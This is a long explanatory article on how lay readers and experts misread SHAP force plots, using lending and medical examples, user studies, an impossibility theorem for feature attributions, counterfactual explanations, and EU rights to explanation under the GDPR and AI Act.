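Small samples also make the results hard to interpret. Suppose one group sees a bar chart and another sees a force plot, each person answers one rank question, and the true rates of correct answers are 87% and 77%. The study would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Asking each person more questions reduces the number needed, but 10 or 20 people would still be far too few. A small study that finds no difference between charts therefore usually hasn't shown that they are equally good.

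A lender can test its own plot on a small group, because it only needs to find common mistakes, which takes fewer people than detecting a 10-point gap between two charts. It could show 30 people without training in machine learning the plot for an invented applicant and ask them for the predicted risk, the average risk, the largest contribution and whether one blue segment raises or lowers the risk. It should also ask what would happen if the applicant's savings doubled, with "the plot does not show this" as one of the answers. If 10 of the 30 give the left end of the bar as the average risk, the plot needs a clearer label, even if they rate it highly.

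## Judging the whole model from explanations of single predictions

A loan officer who reads many force plots will start to form an idea of how the lender's model works. If short employment added 8 percentage points to one applicant's risk, she may expect it to add about 8 points to the next applicant's. Even if she read the first plot correctly, it gives her no reason to expect this.

### One fact, four contributions

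In the loan example, the +8 for short employment is an average of changes that range from 4 to 12 points, and the plot does not show this range.

The average itself differs between applicants. Suppose that a quarter of the background cases have a missed payment, half have short employment, half have savings, and the three features are independent. Together with the averages in the loan example, these proportions determine the prediction for every possible applicant. Four of the eight possible applicants have short employment:

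| Missed payment | Savings | Predicted risk | Contribution of short employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 36% | +8 |
| yes | no | 64% | +10 |
| no | yes | 12% | +4 |
| no | no | 24% | +6 |

An officer who has seen only the first applicant's plot might use it to estimate the second applicant's risk. She would start at 20%, add 18 points for the missed payment and 8 for short employment, count the lack of savings as zero, and get 46%. The model predicts 64%. For this applicant, the missed payment adds 24 points, short employment adds 10, and the lack of savings adds 10.

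Curved relationships cause similar trouble even without joint effects. If a model predicts the highest risk for the youngest and oldest applicants, age might contribute +5 for a 22-year-old, −3 for a 45-year-old and +4 for a 72-year-old. Someone who saw only the first two plots would probably conclude that risk falls with age.

A linear model with independent features is the exception. In such a model, each contribution is a fixed weight times the feature's distance from its average, so the officer could find the weight from a single plot if she knew the average. But a force plot doesn't show the averages, or whether the model is linear. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, say that a feature attribution doesn't specify joint effects or each feature's overall importance. In their example, location matters most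 to a house-price model overall, but size matters more for one particular home.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Even experts disagree about whether explanations of single decisions make a model understandable. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, one participant thought SHAP explanations did, while two others thought they could be misleading.

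One reason to expect people to be misled is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how things work better than we do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the illusion in 2002, found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to explain how something worked. Researchers have found the illusion with subjects such as bicycles, tides and voting. It is weaker for plain facts such as the names of capitals, probably because people can more easily tell whether they know them.

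*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why SHAP values might encourage this illusion. People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together, and a SHAP explanation lists the parts with a number for each. People also turn a few memorable cases into a general rule, and notice the exceptions only when they try to state the rule. Additivity may make the illusion worse, because nothing seems to be missing when the contributions add up exactly to the prediction.

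### Sixteen loans in a shaded table

To test this, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine they were private lenders on a crowdlending website. Each participant saw a table of 16 loan requests and the predicted risk of default for each. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk from the base value of 32%, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and stronger shading meant a larger contribution. Participants could point at a cell to see the contribution as a number. They could also load 16 other requests, or invent a request and see the model's prediction for it.

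The researchers presented ordinary SHAP values in a spreadsheet-like layout rather than in force plots because earlier work had found that even machine-learning experts struggled with SHAP's own charts. The model consisted of 100 decision trees and used seven features, whose values allow 384 combinations.

Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 others took part online on their own. About two-thirds of all participants said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They explored the table for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, took an eight-question test and then saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing how important the features were relative to each other and 7 meant also knowing how they interacted. The online group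 also gave an earlier rating, after five minutes with only the predictions.

| Rating given after | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group's average rating fell by 0.87 points between exploring the table and seeing their results, and the online group's fell by 1.11. In the moderated group, 25 of the 40 participants finished with a lower rating than they gave after exploring, as did 77 of the 107 in the online group.

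Six of the test questions asked participants to place the model's prediction for a new request in one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. The other two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would give an average of 1.86 correct answers out of eight. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so participants had learned something, but they got only about one more answer right than they would have by guessing. On the range questions, choosing a neighbouring range counted as wrong. Participants missed by just over one range on average, compared with 1.7 ranges for random guessing.

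People's ratings were overconfident, but it is unclear how much of the overconfidence came from SHAP. The online participants rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, and seeing the SHAP values raised that by only 0.42. Everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so it is unknown whether people who hadn't seen them would have lowered their ratings just as much.

The online group's ratings also hardly moved until participants learned their scores, and a score of three out of eight is an obvious reason to rate oneself lower. In the original experiments on the illusion, trying to explain was enough to lower ratings, but here it was enough only in the moderated group, whose members spent more than twice as long exploring the table. Even that drop may not be specific to the model. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that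 explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion about an unrelated one, so writing the explanation may have made some participants more modest in general.

Six of the moderated participants described their thinking aloud. They began by scanning the colours and reading down columns, and one looked for "global heuristics that always apply". Another decided early on that credit history determined the prediction, then loaded more requests and found one that broke the rule. Exceptions like this often led to closer analysis. Participants copied the odd request into the simulator and changed one value at a time, or compared it with a similar request, neither of which a loan officer can do with a single force plot.

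All six realised that features interacted, but they often overestimated or underestimated how much. For example, they remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but forgot that gender had also played a part. Some assumed that having more dependents must always push the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

Most participants (85% of the moderated group and 69% of the online group) agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. A lender could train its loan officers similarly, by having them predict the model's output for new applicants and then showing them the answers.

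### Predicting the model's mistakes

Learning from single cases is also difficult for people with technical training. The 46 participants in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* had experience in machine learning or data science. Twenty-two saw SHAP explanations and 24 saw LIME explanations of a model that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. The researchers named the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about things like crime.

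In one task, participants studied explanations of the model's predictions for three homes in the low-price class, then answered questions about two new homes. The SHAP group averaged 8.2 points for a home that the model classified with more confidence, but 5.6 for one close to the boundary between two classes. The LIME group scored about the same on both.

In the next task, participants saw one explained home from each price class and had to predict which class the model gave two others, both of which it had misclassified. The SHAP group got only 15 of 44 answers right, and the LIME group got 20 of 48. SHAP users often named the home's true class instead, so they had some idea of what it was but could not tell where the model would go wrong, which is what a loan officer most needs to know.

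The participants then answered the same questions again, with additional explanations of homes that the model had misclassified and of others near the boundary. Correct answers rose to 23 of 44 with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. The improvement for SHAP was statistically significant in one analysis of the scores and just short of significance in another. An improvement makes sense because a case near the boundary, unlike a typical one, shows where the output changes. But practice may account for part of the gain, since everyone was answering for the second time and no group did so without the additional explanations.

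Eight SHAP users found the charts very confusing and said the changing scales had misled them. A different scale on each chart matters little to someone reading only one, but anyone trying to learn how a model works has to compare several. The researchers therefore recommend fixed scales.

About three-quarters of the participants said that the explanations did not tell them enough to work out a new case. They judged less reliably which questions were hard. Of 20 people asked to compare the two homes in the first task, 15 found the first home harder, yet none of them answered the questions about the second correctly. Kaufman and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.33) between how well people felt they understood and their measured comprehension. Among SHAP users, those with more machine learning experience scored higher, so lay readers would probably find these tasks even harder.

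### When there is only one rule to learn

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment with the shaded loan table. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a study of 102 university students, reports that explanations from AI chatbots increase the illusion of explanatory depth, but a chatbot's answer is very different from a set of SHAP values.

In a closer comparison, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can learn a rule when the explanations always point to it. Participants saw wavy lines and had to predict whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Each line contained either a peak, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B, and a heatmap marked its location. Similar random bumps elsewhere in the line made the peak or valley hard to find without the heatmap. The rule involved no interactions, and participants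 practised on 20 lines with feedback before the test.

The 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps predicted 69% of the test cases correctly, against 50% for guessing. Some were right nearly every time, others were close to chance, and only 14 could describe the rule. Another group, whose heatmaps covered only 70% of the right area, averaged 54%. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so users with a faulty explanation could not rely on their impression of it.

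Baer and colleagues found that many people struggle to infer even a simple rule from explained examples, so interactions between features are probably only part of the reason for the low scores on the loan test. However, their study did not use SHAP, and its heatmaps did not distinguish positive from negative contributions.

### Questions that the explanation leaves open

Readers can avoid a false conclusion about the model if they recognise that the plot does not contain the answer. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people recognise this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), a study of 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. For each of four types of explanation, participants marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation could settle one of the statements but not the other.

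The explanations were the model's full structure, a map of how the prediction varied with two features, a change that would reverse the prediction, and a bar chart of feature importance. With the bar chart, 68% of people correctly judged the statement they could settle from it. The published regression implies that only about 20% recognised that they could not settle the other statement, such as whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise her predicted risk. Those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

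The bar chart showed how important each feature was to a whole model, not SHAP values, and it didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The models were also simple ones (logistic regression and a decision tree). Readers were therefore tempted to infer something about one person from a chart of the whole model, whereas readers of a force plot are tempted to judge the whole model from one prediction. The exact figures don't apply to SHAP, but people probably also answer questions that a SHAP chart doesn't settle, since 91% did so when asked about a change in one feature of a house. Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are easier to over-interpret. This is less certain, because they compared only four types of explanation, each with its own questions.

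*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a follow-up, did use SHAP values for single predictions. The model scored applications for a higher credit card limit, and most of the 316 participants knew little about AI. Among the 54 who saw only a SHAP explanation and a short note on what it conveyed, 67.6% of answers were correct when the explanation contained the information needed to answer. When it did not, people chose "cannot tell from this explanation" only 28.7% of the time. Some of the questions that the explanation could not answer were about the whole model, such as whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants, and others were about changes to the applicant's own details. The published score combines the two, so it does not show how many people mistook the feature ranking for one applicant for the model's overall ranking.

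Before the test, two other groups discussed the SHAP explanations of two example applicants with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test itself. In one group, the chatbot only told people why the explanation could not answer a question, and they later recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions. In the other, it also showed them a different explanation that could answer it, and they recognised 65.7%. Both groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot, and the extra time may have helped. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, to about 80%, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

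Adding the model's overall ranking of features without comment did not always help. In interviews before the online test, one person saw this ranking after a SHAP explanation, could not understand why the two differed, and called it "very confusing". A lender that gives its loan officers both rankings should add a sentence such as "This plot is for one applicant only, and the same detail can count for more or less in another application."

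## Finding out what would change a prediction

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change before she applies again, or what to contest. For *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people who knew online services such as those for credit cards and insurance. Eight said they would keep changing their details to see what moved the decision in their favour. A force plot can mislead an applicant about what to change, although it looks like a guide because it shows which features raised the risk and by how much.

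In the sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's user study, a patient with both fever and cough scores 2, a patient with only one of them scores 5, and a patient with neither scores 0. A force plot for the patient with both symptoms shows each contributing +1, so a reader could wrongly conclude that curing one would lower the score to 1.

The loan example has a less extreme version of the same problem. With the same background cases as in the previous section, changing one of her details at a time gives:

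| Change to her application | Contribution on the plot | New prediction | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | +18 | 12% | −24 points |
| Longer employment | +8 | 16% | −20 points |
| No savings | −10 | 64% | +28 points |

Longer employment would lower her risk almost as much as having no missed payment, although short employment has the smallest segment on the plot and seems to matter less than half as much as the missed payment. If the lender's limit is 20%, longer employment would be enough for approval. This is the most useful fact for her because she cannot undo the missed payment.

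Her contribution of +8 is much smaller than 20 for two reasons. Half of the background cases also have short employment, so the plot compares her with a mixture of people rather than with someone in a long-held job. The calculation combines her short employment with other people's details, and short employment matters much less for people without a missed payment.

### The shares, the model and the world

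An applicant who asks how her short employment affected her prediction could mean three things. She may want to know how much of the gap between her prediction and the average the method attributes to it, which is the SHAP value. She may want to know what the model would output if that entry were different, which the lender can find out by changing the entry and running the model again. Or she may want to know what would happen if she actually stayed in her job longer, which neither the SHAP value nor the second run can show.

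The prediction depends on what the applicant types into the form. If she enters three years of employment instead of six months, it falls to 16%, even if she is lying. Whether actually staying in the job for three years would make her more likely to repay depends on her and her employer. In the lender's records, people with long employment may have repaid more often partly because they were healthier or had richer families, and she won't gain those advantages by waiting.

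Real changes also tend to affect several features at once. If she waits, she gets older and may save more. A better-paid job would raise her income but reset her length of employment, and paying off a debt could use up her savings. To predict the result of her next application, the lender would have to enter all these changes into the model together.

Sarpong and Commey describe confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the results are causal only under assumptions researchers rarely state. The most common version of SHAP is called "interventional", which may add to the confusion. It does run the model with replaced inputs, but it averages over many replacements, which may not include the change the applicant has in mind.

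### Why the contribution can't settle the direction

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved how little a contribution can reveal about the model's response to a change. In an invented example, two models predict the risk of default from income alone. The background data consist of two people, who earn 20,000 and 60,000, and the applicant earns 40,000.

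| Income | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30% | 10% |
| 35,000 | 35% | 25% |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 30% | 30% |
| 45,000 | 25% | 35% |
| 60,000 | 10% | 30% |
| **Base value** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Contribution of income** | **+10** | **+10** |

The force plots for models A and B are identical, each with one red segment from 20% to 30%, so nobody could tell from the plot which model the lender uses. But a raise of 5,000 would lower the applicant's risk by 5 points in model A and increase it by 5 points in model B.

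Models that treat her the same way can also produce different plots. If model A gave a risk of 60% at an income of 20,000, its base value would be 35% and her income would contribute −5 instead of +10, although the predictions for anyone earning between 35,000 and 45,000 would stay the same. If the risk at 20,000 were 50%, her income would contribute zero, yet each extra 1,000 would still lower her risk by a percentage point. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, which doesn't follow in general.

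The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if its contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used with neural networks.

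The data and the model must also meet some conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the background data must lie outside the range of changes she is asking about. The model must come from a class that includes models combining any given behaviour inside that range with any bent line outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition.

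Now suppose someone looks at the contribution of income and guesses whether the risk falls or rises as income goes up. Let the sensitivity be the chance of a correct guess when the risk falls, and the specificity the chance of a correct guess when it rises, each for the model on which the guesser does worst. Under the conditions above,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the contribution can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The same is true for any other pair of behaviours, such as "income matters here" and "income makes no difference here".

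The proof uses the same idea as the table. Completeness ties a feature's contribution to the model's average output over the background data, and that average depends on what the model does far from the applicant. Whatever the model does near her, its output elsewhere can be chosen to produce any contribution. Linearity extends this result to models with many features, because it fixes the contribution of a feature whose effect is separate from the others.

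### How often it goes wrong in practice

A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, but a lender may never build a model like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They studied one family of very simple, single-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a case at x = 1 and a suitable background, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the direction of the model's response between 25% and 50% of the time.

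They also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three standard image datasets. For each case they moved a feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded whether the output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease. Then they tried to predict this direction from whether the feature's contribution was above a threshold. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Some simpler methods, which examine the model only near the case, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

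The result about direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. In a linear model, a feature's contribution depends on how far its value is from the average. A positive contribution means that the output rises with the feature if the applicant is above average, and falls if she is below. An analyst who knew the averages could therefore get every direction right, but a rule that only applies a threshold to the contribution could do no better than guessing. Lay readers may well apply the same rule to a force plot, taking red to mean "more of this raises my risk". In the house-price experiment, 91% of participants named a direction when the chart did not show one.

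Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the size of a contribution shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in the feature. This objection applies less to that test, which ignored the contribution's sign. SHAP's results were again mostly close to guessing.

### What contributions are still good for

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their contributions determine their weights. A lender can also constrain a more complicated model so that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. The applicant can then be sure of the direction of income's effect, but only from the lender's promise about the model, not from the plot.

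The theorem does not rule out using contributions to explain how this prediction differs from the average. If they are calculated exactly with the interventional rule, a red segment for a missed payment also means that the model used this record, and the applicant can check whether the record is correct.

However, a separate impossibility result in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that a list of separate contributions can fail to represent even extremely simple functions if they contain just one group of correlated features. The paper proposes neural networks that explain their predictions by assigning contributions to groups of features instead. The sickness score shows why this might help. A single contribution of +2 for "fever and cough together" would be correct, and it wouldn't suggest that curing only one of them is an improvement.

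### Running the model again

The most reliable way to learn how a model responds to a change is to make the change and run the model again. Answering one what-if question about one applicant takes a single run, but searching for any change that matters takes more, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many.

Suppose we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%, and the output can't change faster than the features do when both are on comparable scales. By their formula, five random tries with a single feature have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so if ten can change together, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. That is a lot for one applicant, but SHAP also takes a lot of computation. For the tables, the same researchers computed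 SHAP values with 100 background samples and 500 groups of features, or 50,000 combinations.

The applicant usually can't run the model herself, so she depends on the lender to run it for her or to offer a web page where she can try out changes. A counterfactual explanation, also called a contrastive explanation, instead starts from the result she wants and gives a small change that would produce it. Its reference point is the lender's limit rather than the average prediction.

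*The explanation dialogues*, the 2025 study of explanations under European data protection law, includes an example. An unemployed 32-year-old without a checking account wants to borrow 1,282 euros for furniture, and the model rejects anyone with a risk score of 0.5 or more. The SHAP plot starts from an average of 0.3 and accounts for the rise to 0.68. A program called DiCE, which looks for several different small changes that reverse a decision, found two for much the same application:

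- have an overdrawn checking account and at least three dependents;
- have an overdrawn checking account and a guarantor.

Both suggestions are correct about the model, but the first is absurd advice because nobody should take on three dependents to buy furniture. A programmer can set the software to leave such features unchanged, but someone then has to decide which features an applicant can reasonably change. The model also learned from German loans made between 1973 and 1975, so its response to an overdrawn account is a poor guide to what makes people repay today.

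Another program in the study, LORE, gives rules. Its rule for this applicant was that credit would be "good" if her checking account value were above 0.50 and everything else stayed the same. That number is on a rescaled axis, so it means nothing to a customer. Participants also complained that the rule didn't show what would happen if her other circumstances changed.

Most refusals have many counterfactuals, each describing one way to get a different decision. A lender that shows only one may leave out an easier one. The applicant may also act on it for a year and then find that the lender has replaced the model. Researchers also know little about how people use these explanations. According to a 2021 survey cited in *The explanation dialogues*, only 21% of the methods had been tested with people.

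### Lay users with a force plot and editable inputs

In their 2021 experiment, Hoque and Mueller let 18 volunteers use a force plot and run the model as often as they liked. The volunteers were aged 19 to 35, and none had expertise in machine learning. Each worked with two displays, one for a model of house prices and one for a model of diabetes, and the researchers varied the order. One display had boxes for changing the inputs, a force plot for the current prediction and a bar chart of each feature's overall importance. The other was a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and users could change the values in the diagram itself.

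A typical task was to lower the price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. The diagram and the SHAP charts both showed predictions from the same causal model. In such a model, a feature that affects the price only through the property tax no longer affects it once the user sets the tax directly. The diagram showed this by blurring the arrows into the tax, while the SHAP charts gave such features zero importance.

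| Average per participant | SHAP charts | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to features that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 |
| Rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 6.11 |
| Rated ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.08 | 5.96 |

With the SHAP charts, about 45% of all changes were to features that could not affect the result, compared with 29% with the diagram. This difference was statistically significant, but those in the total number of changes, their total size and the time taken were not. With either display, participants made about seven changes to features that did matter, and they trusted the two displays equally. Hoque and Mueller reported no accuracy score, so the experiment shows how much effort people spent but not who did the task better.

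Participants kept changing features that had no effect, although they could see that the effect was zero. Some suspected that these features might start to matter later, or that they affected other features indirectly. These were reasonable guesses about a real town, where a new factory could well change taxes and, through them, house prices. But the participants had confused what would happen in a real town with how the model would respond, and the SHAP charts didn't help them tell the two apart.

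The comparison favoured the diagram because the main measure of understanding was whether people noticed what the blurred arrows showed. A lender would also need to know the causes behind its data to draw such a diagram, and Hoque and Mueller limited their diagram to about nine variables. The experiment provides little evidence about force plots on their own, since both groups of charts came with a working model. But it suggests that people can waste many of their what-if questions even when they can ask as many as they like.

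### Contesting a refusal

If the applicant thinks the refusal is wrong, she needs grounds for an objection more than advice on how to satisfy the model. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain decisions made entirely by machine the right to ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The law's preamble also mentions a right to an explanation, but its article on automated decisions does not, and legal scholars have long argued about whether such a right exists.

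For *The explanation dialogues*, nine legal experts reviewed explanations of refused loans in a questionnaire, acting as the bank's consultants, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Eight of the experts saw SHAP plots for single applicants, and they split evenly on whether the plots would let a customer contest the decision effectively. One expert commented that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would know where to inquire further. The researchers take the opposite view, that people can't contest a decision unless they understand how the model works and why it reached that result.

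Who is right depends on what went wrong. If the plot shows a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can object as soon as she reads the label, even if she thinks the base value is zero. If the record is correct but she believes the model gives it too much weight, she needs to know what the 18 points mean and what they are relative to. If she suspects discrimination, the plot may not help at all. The experts largely considered SHAP plots inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and some of those interviewed wanted lenders to add a justification explaining why it is acceptable to decide this way.

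A small majority of participants thought the counterfactuals from DiCE would help a customer contest a decision. One liked that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought the suggestions would please customers who wanted to improve their credit, but could not see how the suggestions would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The researchers asked a few experts, mostly academics from their own network, and did not test any customers.

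### What the law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm behind the assessment, told her little more than her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, claiming the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this broke the GDPR, but the city authority in Vienna refused to enforce the decision. Another court then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to tell her.

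According to the court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a what-if answer. The passage quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen also requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. A firm that relies on a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

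The press release does not mention SHAP or any other method. A clearly labelled force plot would show an applicant which of her data counted and give a number for each, but it would not show what the prediction would have been with different data. A plot in log-odds with half its labels missing would be hard to call intelligible.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most of those that assess people's credit. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that a loan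 officer makes with a model's help. A force plot explains the model's output, so the lender would still have to explain what the officer did with it.

Article 86 of the Act formally applies already, but a lender could argue that applicants cannot use it before 2 December 2027. Provisions without a special date have applied since 2 August 2026, according to a timeline from the law firm Abreu Advogados, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains the duties for high-risk systems. But Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems of this type as 2 December 2027.

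Until that is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A lender can make its force plot more useful to a refused applicant by adding the result of one more run of the model: "If you had been in your job for longer and all your other details were the same, our model would have put your risk at 16%, below our limit of 20%." The lender should also tell her that this result describes the current model and does not guarantee approval of a later application.

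## Deciding when to rely on a prediction

A force plot improves a loan officer's reliance on the model if she follows more of its correct predictions and overrules more of its wrong ones than she would without the plot. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of people who assess tutors' feedback with help from AI, uses the standard terms "over-reliance" for following the AI when it is wrong and "under-reliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

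An applicant will either repay or default, so one outcome can't show whether an estimated 36% risk of default was right. Researchers therefore turn the estimate into a yes-or-no forecast or judge many estimates together.

### Trust, acceptance and good decisions

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Acceptance is a behaviour, measured by how often people follow the model. Decision quality depends on outcomes, such as whether the applicants a loan officer approved repaid their loans. These three can differ. Kaufman and colleagues note that people may accept a model's recommendation while distrusting the model. The officer might do so because overruling the model requires filling in a form.

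Higher acceptance can also hide worse judgement. In an invented test, loan officers decide on 100 past applications, and the model's forecast is right for 80 of them. Without any help the officers get 70 right. The table shows what they do with the forecast alone, and with the forecast plus one of two plots:

| | Forecast alone | With a persuasive plot | With an informative plot |
|---|---|---|---|
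| Right forecasts followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong forecasts followed | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Acceptance | 72% | 94% | 76% |
| Correct decisions | 76% | 78% | 88% |

The persuasive plot makes officers follow nearly every forecast, so they catch only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 12. Their decisions still improve slightly overall, because the model is right more often than they are and relying on it more tends to help. A researcher who looked only at the total number of correct decisions would conclude that the plot had improved their judgement. She has to count the results for right and wrong forecasts separately to see that they catch fewer errors.

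The choice of comparison matters as much. With the persuasive plot, officers get 8 more decisions right than they do with no help, but the forecast alone accounts for 6 of those 8. A fair test of a plot therefore gives everyone the prediction and only some people the plot. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly defines the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. When it applied this measure to an earlier experiment on spotting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. So explanations can improve decisions more than the prediction alone does, at least for text, where readers can check the passage themselves.

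A lender that wants to run such a test on old applications has repayment records only for the people it approved, so it can't tell how many of its refusals were mistakes.

### What a plot can reveal about an error

A force plot will probably expose some errors and not others. In the loan example, if the officer knows that the bank recorded the missed payment wrongly, she can see from the payment's long red segment that the mistake had a large effect on the prediction. She can then correct the record and run the model again.

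But suppose the record is accurate and the applicant lost her job yesterday. The model has no feature for this, so the plot doesn't change, and its contributions still add up to 36%. Additivity holds whether a prediction is right or wrong, so it isn't evidence that the prediction is good.

Some plots fall between these cases because they have an odd segment, such as one where higher savings raise the risk. The segment could be a sign of a faulty model or of a joint effect that the officer hasn't thought of. She may also explain the segment away. *AI Knows Best?* summarises research showing that people who see a flawed explanation of a correct decision mostly don't doubt the decision at first, but try to reconcile the explanation with it.

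### Prescience and the missing comparison

The best-known test of SHAP with professionals took place in anaesthesia. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues presented a system called Prescience in a 2017 preprint, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, and published a journal version in 2018. Prescience predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, from the electronic records a hospital collects during an operation. The researchers built and tested it on 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

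The explanation was a bar much like a force plot, with purple for features that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. A shorter version gave the numbers as multipliers. For one patient, a normal pulse multiplied the odds of hypoxaemia by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors by 1.2. Together these made the odds 2.4 times the typical level. (These are contributions in log-odds, converted into multipliers.)

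Five practising anaesthesiologists, who were experts in the subject of the predictions but not necessarily in machine learning, watched replays of recorded operations on a website. In 198 tasks they estimated, before the operation, the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it. In another 523 they estimated the risk over the next five minutes. The researchers split the cases for each kind of task into two sets, and each doctor had Prescience's help with only one set, so no doctor judged the same case twice.

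The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
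| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a lot, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they received the risk score and the explanation together, and no group received the score alone. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, better than the doctors did with the full display. The whole improvement could therefore have come from the score. The explanation may have added to the improvement or reduced it by giving doctors reasons to depart from a good estimate. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

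The test may underestimate both the doctors' judgement and the explanation's usefulness. In an operating theatre, an anaesthesiologist can see the patient and may notice things missing from the records, which is when overruling a model makes most sense. The doctors in the test also only estimated a risk and were not asked to choose a treatment. An explanation could be more useful for that choice, since an anaesthesiologist can change a low volume of air per breath.

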